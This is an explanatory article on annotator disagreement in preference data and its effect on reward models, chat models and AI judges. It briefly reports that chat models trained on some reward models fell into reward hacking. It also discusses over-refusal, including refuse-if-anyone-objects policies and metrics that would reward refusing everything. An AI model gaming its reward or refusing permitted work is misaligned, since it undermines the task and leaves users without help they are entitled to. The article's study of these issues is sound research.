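2. Estimate each annotator's accuracy. Ana matches the provisional answers on 90% of items, and Ben and Chloe each match them on 80%.
3. Recalculate the answers. When Ana is outvoted, the chance that she is right and the other two are wrong is proportional to 0.9 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.036. The chance of the reverse is proportional to 0.1 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.064. Ana is therefore right with probability 0.036 / 0.100, or 36%. By the same method, Ben is right on only 10% of the items where he is outvoted.
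4. Estimate the accuracies again, using these probabilities instead of the majority labels. Ana's is now 89%, and Ben's and Chloe's are 76%.

The next round starts from the new accuracies. In the fourth round, Ana's chance of being right when outvoted passes 50%. The estimated accuracies eventually settle at about 95% for Ana and 72% for the other two, and the method chooses Ana's label on all ten items where she was outvoted.

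This example gives each annotator a single accuracy, but the full method estimates a separate error rate for each right answer. *Understanding Programmatic Weak Supervision via Source-aware Influence Function* (2022) gives the formula as the number of times an annotator gave a particular label when the right answer was c, divided by the number of items they labelled whose right answer was c. Separate rates are useful for questions such as whether a response is harmful, because some annotators often miss harm but rarely report it where there is none.

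*Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026) tested Dawid-Skene on simulated votes with known answers. With three, five or seven votes per item, it recovered the right label six to seven percentage points more often than a majority vote. Giving each annotator a single weight barely improved on the majority vote. The simulated pool included some adversarial annotators, and without them Dawid-Skene's advantage fell to between 3.0 and 3.5 points. Human labels provide some support too. In *Help! Need Advice on Identifying Advice* (2020), which asked crowdworkers to find advice in sentences, Dawid-Skene labels matched experts' labels better than majority labels did.

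The method needs enough labels from each person to estimate their errors. Xu and Jurgens note that such models can perform poorly when labels are sparse, which would be a problem for a pool whose members label about 20 items each. Two remedies they cover are to pull each person's estimate towards the pool's average, and to count a trained classifier's predictions as an extra annotator's votes.

A more serious problem arises when there is no right answer. In the earlier example, 80 annotators prefer brief replies to requests for advice and 20 prefer thorough ones, and each follows their own preference 90% of the time. Once the method treats the brief reply as correct, it will estimate that the minority are right 10% of the time. It then counts a minority member's vote for the thorough reply as strong evidence for the brief one, and so favours the brief reply more than if that person had not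 voted.

### Why one score cannot show a split

A soft label avoids this, but a 75% share for A can come from two different populations. In one, everybody has the same weak preference and picks A 75% of the time. In the other, three quarters of people always pick A and one quarter always pick B. The reward model learns a reward gap of 1.10 either way. Giving everyone A would be reasonable for the first population, but in the second it would fail the same quarter of users every time.

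Comparing more pairs of responses can distinguish a weak shared preference from a split population, though a single score per response still can't represent the difference. Suppose 75% of annotators choose a short response over a medium one, and 75% choose the medium one over a long one. If everyone shares a weak preference that follows the Bradley-Terry formula, the two score gaps add up to 2.20, and short should beat long 90% of the time. If instead 75% of annotators always want the shorter response and the rest always want the longer one, short beats long only 75% of the time. No three scores can produce 75% for all three comparisons under the formula. The best-fitting scores predict 68% for each of the first two and 82% for short against long.

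Reinforcement learning then exaggerates whatever gap the reward model has learned. As Liu and colleagues show, under the usual penalty for moving away from the starting model, the ideal trained model gives each response a probability proportional to:

starting probability × exp(score / τ)

Here τ is the strength of the penalty. Suppose the starting model is equally likely to give A and B, and the gap is 1.10. If τ is 1, the trained model gives A three times as often as B, which matches the vote. If τ is 0.1, it gives A 59,049 times as often (3 to the power of 10). Even if the reward model learns the split perfectly, the chatbot trained with it can end up almost never giving the response that a quarter of people wanted.

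### How reward models score disputed items

Zhang and colleagues, who traced the causes of disagreement in MultiPref and HelpSteer2, also trained reward models on the two datasets. Starting from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, they trained some models on one combined label per item and others on every individual label as a separate example. They tested the models on 500 held-out items from each dataset.

One of the models predicted HelpSteer2's helpfulness scores. The table shows the average gap between the scores it gave the two responses after training on combined labels.

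| Held-out items | Average gap |
|---|---|
| Annotators agreed on a preference | 1.57 |
| Annotators preferred different responses | 1.22 |
| Some clearly preferred one response and some the other | 1.34 |
| Most annotators marked a tie | 0.86 |

The model was about 85% as decisive on the most sharply disputed items as on the agreed ones. Zhang and colleagues found a similar pattern in Bradley-Terry models, even those trained on every label. Training on every label made the models less confident on agreed items as well as disputed ones. On MultiPref items where annotators agreed, the average predicted probability for the response a model favoured fell from 79% to 67%.

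This is consistent with the soft-label formula, which gives an evenly split item a gap of zero, because that formula describes items in the training data. For a new item, the reward model has to predict from the text whether people will split, and a single score cannot represent that prediction.

Zhang and colleagues therefore built models that predict a distribution. One of these models gives each response a mean score and a variance, so the difference between two responses' scores follows a bell curve. Fixed thresholds divide this curve into labels. A difference of less than 0.5 in either direction is a tie, 0.5 to 1.5 is a slight preference, and anything larger is a clear preference. Training fits the predicted share of each label to the annotators' labels.

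If the mean difference is zero and the standard deviation is 1, the model predicts 38% ties and 13% clear preferences, counting both directions. With a standard deviation of 3, it predicts 13% ties and 62% clear preferences. Preference strength therefore lets the model distinguish annotators who are indifferent from annotators who are split. A second model uses HelpSteer2's individual scores to predict what share of annotators would give a response each score from 1 to 5. It treats a response as divisive if it is likely to get both 1s and 5s.

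The researchers used AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) to measure how well each model detected strongly disputed items. AUROC is the chance that the model ranks a randomly chosen disputed item as more disputed than a randomly chosen one that labellers agreed on. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect detection. For the standard models, the researchers treated a small gap between the scores as a sign of dispute.

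| Reward model | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry, majority label | 0.458 | 0.482 |
| Bradley-Terry, every label | 0.438 | 0.489 |
| Mean and variance, ignoring ties and preference strength | 0.549 | 0.573 |
| Mean and variance, using ties and preference strength | 0.615 | 0.582 |
| Predicted share of each score | Not tested | 0.648 |

The best distributional model raised AUROC by about 0.16 over the standard models on each dataset, with little or no loss of accuracy in predicting which response people preferred. Detection is still weak. Suppose 150 of 1,000 items are strongly disputed, and the model's ratings for the disputed items and for the others follow normal distributions with equal spread. At an AUROC of 0.65, a threshold that catches 91 of the disputed items would also flag about 330 of the other 850.

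### Pairwise calibrated ensembles

A developer can train several reward models that disagree with one another, instead of giving each response a range of scores. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues, 2025) calls such a set pairwise calibrated if, for every pair of responses, the weighted share of reward models that prefer A equals the share of annotators who prefer A. If three of four annotators prefer A, reward models with 75% of the total weight should prefer it too. The developer then trains a separate chat model with each reward model, so the minority's preference still shapes at least one chat model.

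The researchers prove that a set can be small. The number of reward models needed grows only in proportion to 1/ε, where ε is the average squared difference between the models' share and the annotators' share. Finding a perfectly calibrated set is computationally intractable in general, even for a single prompt, so they build one step by step:

1. Train a reward model on the soft labels.
2. Calculate the remaining error on each item. If 75% of annotators prefer A and the first model favours A outright, the error is −0.25.
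3. Train another model on the errors, which pushes it towards B on that item.
4. Readjust all the weights and repeat.

This procedure needs no information about who gave which label, but the same vote shares can come from many different populations. If half of annotators prefer short answers to long ones and half prefer blunt answers to tactful ones, the shares don't show whether these are the same people. If they are, the procedure might produce a reward model for short, tactful answers, which would suit nobody in the pool.

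Halpern and colleagues trained eight reward models from Llama-3-8B on each of four datasets. The table's last column gives the average share of votes for the more popular response.

| Dataset | Pairs | Votes per pair | Average majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPref | 9,413 | 4.0 | 63% |
| PersonalLLM, with reward models as voters | 263,256 | 10 | 76% |
| HelpSteer2 | 21,000 | 3.5 | 74% |
| Reddit summaries | 3,217 | 7.56 | 84% |

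The baseline was the lowest error any single reward model could achieve if it had to favour one response outright, which it would reach by always picking the majority's choice. Sets of two to four models beat this baseline on prompts outside their training data, and the gains levelled off at around six models.

This baseline is easy to beat on MultiPref and HelpSteer2, where the average majority is below 75%. Below that level, predicting a 50–50 split for every pair has a lower squared error than always backing the majority. Two equally weighted reward models that always disagree would predict that split without learning anything about people. The results on PersonalLLM and the Reddit summaries are better evidence, although PersonalLLM's voters were not human. The comparison also left out the predicted probabilities of a single Bradley-Terry model trained on soft labels. These can take any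 value between 0 and 1, so they might have beaten the baseline too.

The researchers also checked that the reward models in a set ranked responses differently, using 100 responses to each of 50 prompts. The rankings differed most for the three general datasets and least for the Reddit summaries. Nobody has yet shown that people whose views are outvoted are happier with the resulting chat models.

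### Variance with anchors

In *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) return to a single reward model that gives each response's reward a mean and a variance. They point out that choices between A and B alone can't determine both. Doubling every mean and every standard deviation leaves all the predicted choices unchanged, so the size of a variance has no fixed meaning.

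They solve this by asking two further questions about each response, for example whether it is acceptable and whether it is excellent. These anchors place the response on a fixed scale. Suppose the threshold for acceptable is −1, the threshold for excellent is 1, and scores are normally distributed across people. If 84% call a response acceptable and 50% call it excellent, its mean is 1 and its standard deviation is 2. If 98% call another response acceptable and 50% call it excellent, its mean is also 1 but its standard deviation is 1. The two responses are equally good on average, but people disagree more about the first.

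Preference datasets often lack such answers, so the researchers generated them with AI. They scored every response with either a public reward model from Skywork or one of two DeepSeek language models, and set the thresholds at the 25th and 75th percentiles. The next table shows accuracy on RewardBench, a test in which one response in each pair is known to be better. All the trained models started from Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct.

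| Reward model | Trained on MultiPref | Trained on HelpSteer3 | Anchor source by itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry, soft label | 71.7% | 79.4% | |
| Bradley-Terry, majority label | 75.9% | 77.7% | |
| Mean and variance, no anchors | 73.2% | 78.7% | |
| With anchors from Skywork | 82.1% | 82.7% | 93.1% |
| With anchors from DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 78.4% | 79.9% | 86.1% |
| With anchors from DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 80.4% | 83.8% | 81.7% |

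Anchors helped in every case here, but the reason is uncertain. The AI judges mostly scored much higher on the test than the models trained without them, so the anchored models may have improved simply by copying the judges' labels. Fang and colleagues don't report training an ordinary reward model on the same anchor labels, which would have tested this. Copying can't be the whole explanation, because one anchored model scored higher than its judge.

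It is also unclear whether the learned variance measures human disagreement. Each anchor came from one AI judge rather than a group of people, and RewardBench has a fixed answer for every pair. The team also discarded the most evenly disputed pairs, those with an exact 50–50 vote. The method did recover the true means and variances in a simulation where both were known.

Fang and colleagues then trained a small chat model with reward models based on MultiPref and judged the results with a larger reward model. The anchored versions did best and stayed stable. The majority-label model and the variance model without anchors soon led to reward hacking, while the soft-label model held up better. This is a point in favour of soft labels, although neither soft nor majority labels were consistently more accurate across the datasets and model sizes.

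The researchers also tried choosing responses by a low percentile of the predicted distribution instead of the mean. At the 10th percentile, the two equally good responses above would score about −1.6 and −0.3, so the less divisive one would be chosen. Low percentiles gave better results according to the judge. Using them also steers a chatbot away from answers that some people love and others hate, which a developer may or may not want.

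### When to keep the majority label

If an item has a correct answer, the people who chose the other response made a mistake. A soft label of 0.75 on a question about a drug dose trains the reward model as if the wrong dose were the better answer for a quarter of people. The same applies to a fixed policy. If a company has decided that its chatbot must not recommend particular shares, the chatbot should not reflect the choice of an annotator who overlooked that rule.

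The majority label is the simplest choice in these cases, and using it seems to sacrifice little accuracy. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, Bradley-Terry models trained on majority labels predicted individual annotators' choices 66.3% of the time on MultiPref and 68.3% on HelpSteer2, against 64.8% and 67.8% for models trained on every label. If the developer knows how reliable its annotators are, a reliability-weighted probability is better. The 94% in the opening example gives a target gap of 2.77, which is large but finite. For the most dangerous mistakes, an expert's decision should replace the vote.

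The case against the majority label is strongest when people apply different values to the same facts. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo, 2026) studied 20,148 social media posts, each labelled as hate speech, offensive or normal by three crowdworkers. For 42.6% of the disputed posts in the test set, annotators disagreed only over whether the post was hateful or merely offensive. The annotators had also highlighted the words behind their decisions. When two of them disagreed in this way, more than half of their highlighted words were the same in 58% of cases. They had apparently noticed the same evidence but had different thresholds for calling a post hateful.

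A classifier trained on the majority labels was 71% confident, on average, when it got these borderline posts wrong. Soft labels reduced this to 65%, and averaging separate predictions for 106 annotators reduced it to 50%. Neither approach made the classifier more accurate on disputed posts, where accuracy stayed between 55% and 58%, compared with at least 80% on posts where annotators agreed. But accuracy was measured against the majority label, so a model that correctly predicted a 2-to-1 split got no credit for predicting the minority label. These were classifiers rather than reward models. Also, with three labels per post, some of the splits must be labelling mistakes.

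Majority labels do the most harm when the same group is always outvoted. If 60% of people prefer the short answer on every item and 40% prefer the long one, a large enough vote will favour the short answer every time, and the training data will not show that anyone preferred the long one. Soft labels preserve the minority's preference in the reward model. Whether the chatbot then serves that minority depends on what the developer does next. Liu and colleagues argue that the developer must first decide whether to estimate an average preference, a separate preference for each group or each person, or a compromise that works across them.

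### What the system should do when people disagree

How a chatbot should respond when it predicts disagreement depends on what people disagree about. If the prompt is ambiguous, the chatbot can ask for clarification or briefly answer each reading. A developer that uses a language model as a judge should check that the judge doesn't penalise requests for clarification. When Zhang and colleagues had a judge score replies to ambiguous prompts, replies that covered several readings averaged 8.48 out of 10, while those that asked for clarification averaged 6.94.

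For matters of taste, such as length or technical level, the chatbot should follow what the user has asked for. Halpern and colleagues suggest choosing, from a set of chat models, the one that best matches the user's stated preference. They prefer this to instructing one model to adopt a viewpoint, because research they cite found that such instructions often produce inconsistent or stereotyped answers. If the user hasn't stated a preference, a sensible default is the answer most people find acceptable, with an offer to expand or shorten it.

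They also propose showing the user several answers, combining them into one, or picking a chat model at random, with probability proportional to its weight. Random choice suits stories and brainstorming because it keeps the results varied, but it would be a bad rule for safety. If a quarter of annotators thought the chatbot should help with a dangerous request, it would help one time in four, and a user could get that help by asking repeatedly.

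Safety questions need a consistent policy. Zhang and colleagues mention one in which the model refuses if any annotator thinks it should. This policy gets stricter as the number of annotators grows. If each annotator independently has a 2% chance of objecting to a harmless request, at least one of 100 annotators will object 87% of the time. A developer would do better to choose what share of annotators must object before the model refuses, and to require a smaller share where the possible harm is greater.

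On contested political or moral questions, Halpern and colleagues consider it safer for a chatbot to answer neutrally, or sometimes refuse, than to give its own opinion or repeat the population's. They warn, however, that neutral wording can carry a bias and that frequent refusals make a chatbot less useful. When annotators disagree about a settled fact, the chatbot should give the correct answer, however many of them got it wrong.

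Current models detect disagreement poorly, so most of the items they flag will not be seriously disputed. The automatic response to a flag should therefore be one that does little harm if the flag is wrong, such as adding a sentence about the alternative. Refusing, or sending the conversation to a human reviewer, should require further evidence.

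## Measuring how much the result depends on who was hired

However carefully a developer handles disagreement within its pool, different people might have given different labels. To find out, the developer can have a second pool label a sample of the same items under the same instructions, then make three comparisons:

1. Compare the two pools' labels, item by item.
2. Train a reward model on each pool's labels, and test both models on new labels from both pools.
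3. Train a chat model with each reward model, and have both pools judge the answers without knowing which model wrote them.

The three results can differ. Random differences between labels tend to cancel out when a reward model learns from thousands of them, so two pools that often disagree may still produce similar reward models. But a slight preference that most of one pool shares doesn't cancel out, and reinforcement learning can turn it into a large difference in what the chat model writes.

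Two halves of the same pool would also disagree, so each comparison needs a baseline. The developer should split its first pool at random, run the same comparisons between the halves, and attribute to hiring only the amount by which the difference between pools exceeds the difference between halves.

For reward models, the clearest sign that two pools have different preferences is that each model predicts its own pool's labels better than the other pool's. If the first pool's model predicts the first pool's labels 70% of the time and the second pool's 66%, and the second pool's model does the reverse, the pools have somewhat different preferences. If both models did better on the first pool's labels, the second pool would probably just be less consistent.

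### Experts and crowdworkers on the same items

*Whose Gold?* compares expert and crowdworker labels on MultiPref, where two experts and two crowdworkers labelled each item. On 2,885 items, the two experts agreed with each other and so did the two crowdworkers. The experts' label differed from the crowdworkers' on 23.6% of these items, including 9.2% where the two pairs chose opposite winners. In the other disagreements, one pair preferred a response and the other called a tie. A smaller comparison used MT-Bench, a set of conversations judged by both the benchmark's creators and recruited experts. On 246 items where each group was unanimous, the labels differed on 30.5% and the winners were opposite on 8.5%.

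The restriction to unanimous pairs matters because the two experts disagreed on 50.1% of all MultiPref items. Each pool has only two people, so when they disagree, the tie-breaking rule decides the majority label. Across all items, the share with opposite winners is 2.5% if a split pair counts as a tie, and 29.8% if it counts as a vote for whichever of its labels comes first in the order A, B, tie.

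The 9.2% figure has no baseline, so it doesn't by itself show that experts and crowdworkers want different things. Suppose a single population of equally expert annotators, each of whom picks the more popular response 82% of the time, with no ties. Two pairs drawn at random from it would choose opposite winners on about 9% of the items where each pair agreed internally. A fair check would regroup the four labels on each item so that each pair had one expert and one crowdworker, and count again. *Whose Gold?* doesn't report this check.

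The models' win rates provide better evidence that the two pools differ. The analysis averaged the results for each of MultiPref's six models, once with the experts' labels and once with the crowdworkers'. Switching pools changed the win rates by between −2.1 and +2.8 percentage points, with a standard deviation of 1.9. Each model appears about 3,500 times, so chance alone would produce a standard deviation of about one point. The two pools therefore probably favour different models, though only slightly.

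### Why the ranking survived, and why a longer one might not

The order of the six models was the same under both sets of labels. Two neighbours swap places only if the difference between their shifts is larger than the gap between them. That difference has a standard deviation of 2.6 points, which gives the following chances of a swap:

| Gap between neighbouring models | Chance that switching pools swaps them |
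|---|---|
| 11.1 points | Almost none |
| 2.9 points | 13% |
| 2.8 points | 14% |
| 0.8 points | 38% |
| 2.5 points | 17% |

The gaps between models shrink when more models fall in the same range of win rates. If ten models were evenly spaced across the range that these six cover, neighbours would be 2.2 points apart and each neighbouring pair would have a 20% chance of swapping places. The chance that at least one of the nine pairs swaps would be 86%. With twenty models, it would be over 99%.

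*Whose Gold?* supports this calculation by comparing it with real data. The formula gives a 28% chance that the ranking of six evenly spaced models changes, and resampling the real items also changed the ranking 28% of the time. The match is partly a coincidence, because the real models are not evenly spaced, and the same formula gives about 61% when their actual gaps are used. The 0.86 is therefore a rough estimate, but a ten-model ranking would still probably change, since uneven gaps make swaps more likely.

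A stable ranking is also weak evidence about the individual labels, which a reward model learns from. Developers also test AI judges against human labels, and the result can depend on who provided them. Three open-weight judges, two from Qwen and one from Google, matched the crowdworkers' majority label 3.7 to 6.9 points more often than the experts'. A developer that reports how often its AI judge agrees with human labels should state who provided those labels.

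### Two vendors with different habits

Vendors may also affect how strongly annotators express a preference. In HelpSteer3-Preference, Scale AI's annotators expressed strong preferences, while Translated's annotators mostly gave ratings near the middle of the scale. Wang and colleagues could not tell whether the vendors' training or easier multilingual prompts explained the difference.

The rest of the NVIDIA data partly supports each explanation. The multilingual prompts came from ShareGPT, as did most of HelpSteer2's, and HelpSteer2's labels also cluster around the middle, which favours the explanation about prompts. But the coding prompts came from ShareGPT too, and Scale's annotators expressed stronger preferences on those. The standard deviation of their coding labels, on a scale from −3 to 3, was 1.92, close to the 2.04 for general items and well above the 1.70 for multilingual ones.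 Code is unusual, though, because one response may not run, which makes a strong preference easier to give.

NVIDIA could have distinguished between the explanations by sending the same 500 English items to both vendors. Translated's annotators already had to justify their choices in English. If each vendor labelled each item once, a difference of more than about 6 percentage points in the share of "slightly better" marks would be unlikely to be due to chance.

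The difference matters even to a developer that reduces every label to A or B, because annotators who use the middle of the scale produce more near-ties, which NVIDIA left out of reward model training. A training method that gives strong preferences more weight would also weight Scale's items more heavily than Translated's, perhaps only because the vendors instruct their annotators differently.

### Models tuned on different groups' ratings

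Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety*, examined how annotators' backgrounds affected both their ratings and the resulting models. They recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany through Prolific. Each person read five responses and rated, on a five-point scale, how much they agreed that each was toxic, stereotypically biased, emotionally aware, sensitive and helpful. This produced 27,375 ratings of 1,761 responses, with about three people rating each response.

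The prompts all concerned gender and came from public tests of bias and harmful behaviour. Wizard-Vicuna-7B-Uncensored, a small model without safety filtering, generated the responses. It was sometimes instructed, for example, to answer as someone who believes in patriarchy. German participants saw machine translations that a native speaker had checked.

The researchers then estimated how each characteristic affected the ratings while holding the others constant and allowing for differences between individual participants and between items. The table shows every statistically significant result.

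| Group | Compared with | Rating | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | Women | Toxic | 0.82 |
| Men | Women | Stereotypically biased | 0.79 |
| Conservatives | Liberals | Sensitive | 1.28 |
| Conservatives | Liberals | Emotionally aware | 1.27 |
| Black participants | White participants | Sensitive | 1.58 |
| Black participants | White participants | Emotionally aware | 1.44 |
| Ages 51–60 | Ages 18–30 | Helpful | 0.59 |

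The paper describes the first row as men rating responses "18% less toxic", which is easy to misread. An odds ratio of 0.82 means that men's odds of giving a higher toxicity rating are 18% lower than women's. If 40% of women agreed that a response was toxic, about 35% of men would. Germans and Americans did not differ significantly on any of the five ratings. The researchers tested 70 such effects, so three or four would probably look significant by chance, although four of the seven here had p-values of 0.001 or less.

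Next, the researchers used DPO to train seven models on each group's ratings, with equal numbers of ratings from the groups being compared. GPT-4o-mini scored the models' outputs from 0 to 1. Models trained on women's ratings scored 0.035 lower on toxicity than those trained on men's. On emotional awareness, models trained on liberals' ratings scored 0.049 higher than those trained on conservatives', and models trained on White participants' ratings scored 0.046 higher than those trained on Black participants'.

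For comparison, training on everyone's toxicity ratings lowered the toxicity score by 0.242, about seven times the difference between women's and men's models. Training on everyone's ratings of emotional awareness raised that score by only 0.083, so the differences of nearly 0.05 are large relative to that gain.

This is the most direct evidence that the make-up of a pool can change the finished model, but it has several weaknesses. The groups did not rate the same responses. The 138 Black participants gave at most 690 ratings of each quality. If software assigned responses at random, an equally large set of ratings from White participants would cover only about a third of the same responses. Some of the difference between the models may therefore come from which responses each group rated rather than from who rated them.

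The researchers also trained all seven models on the same ratings. All seven gave the same result, so it doesn't depend on the model, but ratings from another 138 Black participants might have produced a different result. Low agreement within each group makes that more likely. Training on random halves of the participants would have shown how much the models vary when the groups differ only by chance.

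The scoring is a bigger problem because GPT-4o-mini applies one standard of emotional awareness to every model, and that standard may be closer to liberal or White participants' views. A model trained on Black participants' ratings could score lower with GPT-4o-mini and still seem more emotionally aware to Black users. Two human experts checked 50 of the scores and agreed with 85%, but nobody asked the groups to judge the models trained on their ratings.

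### Rating scales and rules for disagreement

Ali and colleagues also tested how the format of the ratings affected training. Training on the five-point toxicity ratings lowered the toxicity score by 0.242, compared with 0.225 for a three-point version and 0.198 for a yes-or-no version. They made the shorter scales by merging the five-point answers, and dropped neutral answers from the yes-or-no version. The result therefore shows what a developer loses by discarding preference strength after collecting it, but not how people would have answered if they had seen only two options.

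The next comparison was between ways to handle participants' differing ratings of the same response, which occurred for 85% of responses. The label counts in the table follow from the numbers of ratings and responses.

| Rule | Labels available | Change in toxicity score |
|---|---|---|
| Keep every rating | 5,475 | −0.242 |
| Average the ratings and round | 1,761 | −0.229 |
| Keep the most common rating | 1,761 | −0.158 |
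| Keep the first person's rating | 1,761 | −0.146 |
| Keep only unanimous ratings | About 260 | −0.039 |

Ali and colleagues conclude that keeping every rating works 53% better than a majority vote because disagreement contains useful information. But the rule that did best had three times as much data as the majority vote, and the rule that did worst had very little data.

Averaging is a fairer comparison with the vote, because both leave one label per response, and it reduced toxicity by 45% more than the vote did. The most likely reason is that a vote works badly with about three people and five options. They often give three different ratings, and the researchers broke such ties at random, which would explain why the vote did hardly better than taking one person's rating. The result is a good argument against majority votes on a five-point scale, but a weaker one against a vote between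 A and B.

These tests measure success as lower toxicity, so a model that refused every request would score perfectly. The researchers checked the models' general knowledge but not whether their answers became less helpful. They also started from models without safety filtering, so there was a lot of toxicity to remove. The differences between groups and between rules might be much smaller for a commercial chatbot that rarely produces toxic text, or for ordinary requests about spreadsheets or holidays.

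In this experiment, technical choices changed toxicity more than the raters' gender did. When the researchers trained on toxicity and emotional awareness together, DPO lowered toxicity by 0.159. GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that scores several answers to the same prompt against one another, lowered it by 0.020.

### Annotators who supplied no training data

OpenAI ran a simpler check on InstructGPT by having unscreened annotators, who had supplied none of its training data, compare it with GPT-3. They also preferred InstructGPT by a wide margin, so the model had not learned to please only the people who trained it.

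The agreement rates within each group, 72.6% for the training annotators and 77.3% for the others, are weaker evidence of this, because members of each group could agree with one another this often while the two groups preferred opposite kinds of answer.

OpenAI ran a more informative test on its reward models. It divided its training annotators into five groups and, for each group, trained reward models on the other four groups' labels and tested them on the group left out. The models predicted the choices of annotators whose labels they were trained on 72.4% of the time, and the choices of annotators in the group left out 69.6% of the time. Guessing would be right 50% of the time, so the models kept nearly nine tenths of their advantage over guessing when predicting new people's choices.

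Those new people had passed the same screening test and worked from the same instructions. Even the unscreened group came through the same two companies. The results show that OpenAI could have hired a different 40 people in the same way and probably ended up with a similar model. They don't show what would have happened if the annotators had come from another country or been InstructGPT's customers. The win over GPT-3 is also an easy result to repeat, because the gap is so wide that a shift of several points between pools wouldn't reverse it, though a shift that size might reverse a comparison between two good versions of the same model.

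### Whether annotators' own language reaches the model

After ChatGPT appeared, scientific abstracts started using certain words far more often. "Delves" rose from 0.21 to 14.38 occurrences per million words in biomedical abstracts between 2020 and 2024. One popular explanation is that OpenAI's annotators lived in African countries such as Nigeria, where "delve" is supposedly common in business English, and that they rewarded answers that sounded like their own writing.

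In *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?*, Juzek and Ward (2024) looked for evidence of this. They searched the International Corpus of English, which has samples from many countries, for 21 words that had become much more common and that ChatGPT overuses. The words were not especially common in any variety of English, including Nigerian. However, most of these samples contain only about a million words, and "delve" appeared less than once per million words in the 2020 abstracts. If it is nearly as rare elsewhere, each sample would contain only a handful of cases, too few to reveal even a threefold difference between countries.

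They also compared Llama 2 before and after fine-tuning and RLHF. ChatGPT's abstracts were much more predictable than human ones to the later version, but the two were about equally predictable to the earlier version. This suggests that something in the later stages of training caused the difference, but the comparison can't separate the effect of human preferences from that of the example answers developers also use in those stages.

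In the same study, 201 participants from India chose between abstracts with and without the overused words. When "delve" appeared in the first sentence, they preferred the abstract without it about 58% of the time. They showed no significant preference either way for the other words. Juzek and Ward suspect that some participants already recognised "delve" as a sign of AI writing. Annotators who labelled responses before ChatGPT existed could not have had that reaction, so the original preference is hard to recreate.

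Juzek and Ward (2025), in *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, ran a larger test. They had two versions of Llama 3.2 continue the same abstracts and listed the words that the fine-tuned version used more. "Nuanced", for example, went from 0.6 to 51.4 occurrences per million. They then had the fine-tuned version write many abstracts from the same notes, and paired abstracts containing many of the listed words with abstracts of similar length containing few. They left out abstracts with the best-known AI words, such as "delve".

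The researchers recruited 400 participants from countries in the Global South where English is widely used, 90% of them in Africa. After they removed careless work, 4,039 ratings remained. Participants chose the abstract with more of the listed words 52.4% of the time.

A preference this small could still matter. Under the formula from the previous section, a 52.4% preference with a penalty strength of 0.1 would make the wordier style about 2.6 times as likely as the plainer one. But the evidence is weaker than the paper suggests. Its main test treats all 4,039 ratings as independent, although each participant gave up to 20. The paper's other model allows for differences between participants and items, and its estimate has a margin of error of about 3 points, so the true figure could be 50%. Participants also chose the wordier abstract only 46.6% of the time when it contained "nuanced", the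 word whose use had grown the most.

The first study recruited only in India, and the second did not compare its participants' answers by country, so neither can show that annotators' dialect made the difference. Juzek and Ward leave open two other explanations. Annotators tend to be young, and most of the overused words were already becoming more common before ChatGPT. Annotators in a hurry, wherever they live, may also treat impressive vocabulary as a sign of quality. Giving the same pairs to annotators in Lagos and London, with half of each group under time pressure, would test the effects of both dialect and haste. Human feedback plausibly encouraged these words, but there is no good evidence yet that they came from African English.

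### How well demographics predict a label

If age, gender, race and education largely determined people's labels, a developer could predict how a different pool of annotators would have labelled the same items. *Beyond Demographics* (Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 147,297 ratings by 2,614 annotators in the United States, who had judged how intimate, offensive, polite, safe or positive texts were. The researchers trained Llama 3 8B to predict each person's rating from the text alone, the text plus those four characteristics, or the text plus the annotator's ID number.

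When the model was tested on new texts labelled by annotators it had already seen, the annotators' characteristics improved its predictions a little, and their identification numbers improved them much more. Adding the characteristics to the identification numbers made no real difference. When the model was tested on annotators it had never seen, the characteristics were almost useless.

To explain the contrast, the researchers separated annotators with a unique combination of characteristics from those who shared theirs with others. The improvement came mainly from the unique annotators. If a dataset has only one Asian woman in her sixties with a doctorate, that description identifies her as well as an ID number would, so the model learns how she rates texts rather than how older Asian women in general rate them.

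Xu, Derricks and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives*, are more optimistic. Their model uses an annotator's demographics to choose which specialised parts of a network make each prediction. It predicted ratings better than rival systems on three of five datasets, all with a lot of disagreement. On safety judgements, where demographics had little influence, it did worse than a fine-tuned language model.

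This contradicts the earlier result less than it seems to, because the model's input also identifies the annotator, and in four of the datasets between 85% and 92% of annotators appeared in both the training and test data. The exception was a set of 107,620 comments rated for toxicity, where only 40% of annotators overlapped and the model still outperformed every competing system in every demographic group. That is the best evidence here that group patterns can help, but the systems differed in other ways, so the demographics may not explain the whole advantage.

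Apparent demographic effects can also disappear under a stricter analysis. *Assessing the Reliability of LLMs Annotations in the Context of Demographic Bias* (2025) found that gender did not significantly influence how people labelled tweets once the analysis accounted for differences between individual tweets and annotators. Without that step, a few unusual annotators who each label hundreds of items can make it look as if women and men label differently.

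*Who and What?* (2026) split the annotators of D3CODE, an international dataset of judgements about offensive language, into two halves and analysed each separately, a check that any developer could copy. The only characteristic that had an effect by itself in both halves was a moral value, the importance people attach to caring for others. Other effects, such as a link between Egyptian annotators and abusive nouns, appeared in only one half. A developer that had hired only that half might have concluded that Egyptians judge such words differently.

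Groups can differ on average even when demographics barely help to predict an individual's label. In the earlier example, 40% of women and 35% of men called a response toxic. The best guess for any one person is "not toxic" whatever their gender, so knowing their gender doesn't improve the guess. Changing the pool from half women to all women would raise the share who call the response toxic only from about 38% to 40%.

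Effects may be larger on some subjects. Orlikowski and colleagues cite research suggesting that identity matters most when the text concerns the annotator's own group, as when gay annotators judge homophobic comments. A developer that can afford a second pool for only a few hundred items should start with prompts on such subjects and include a random sample of ordinary prompts for comparison.
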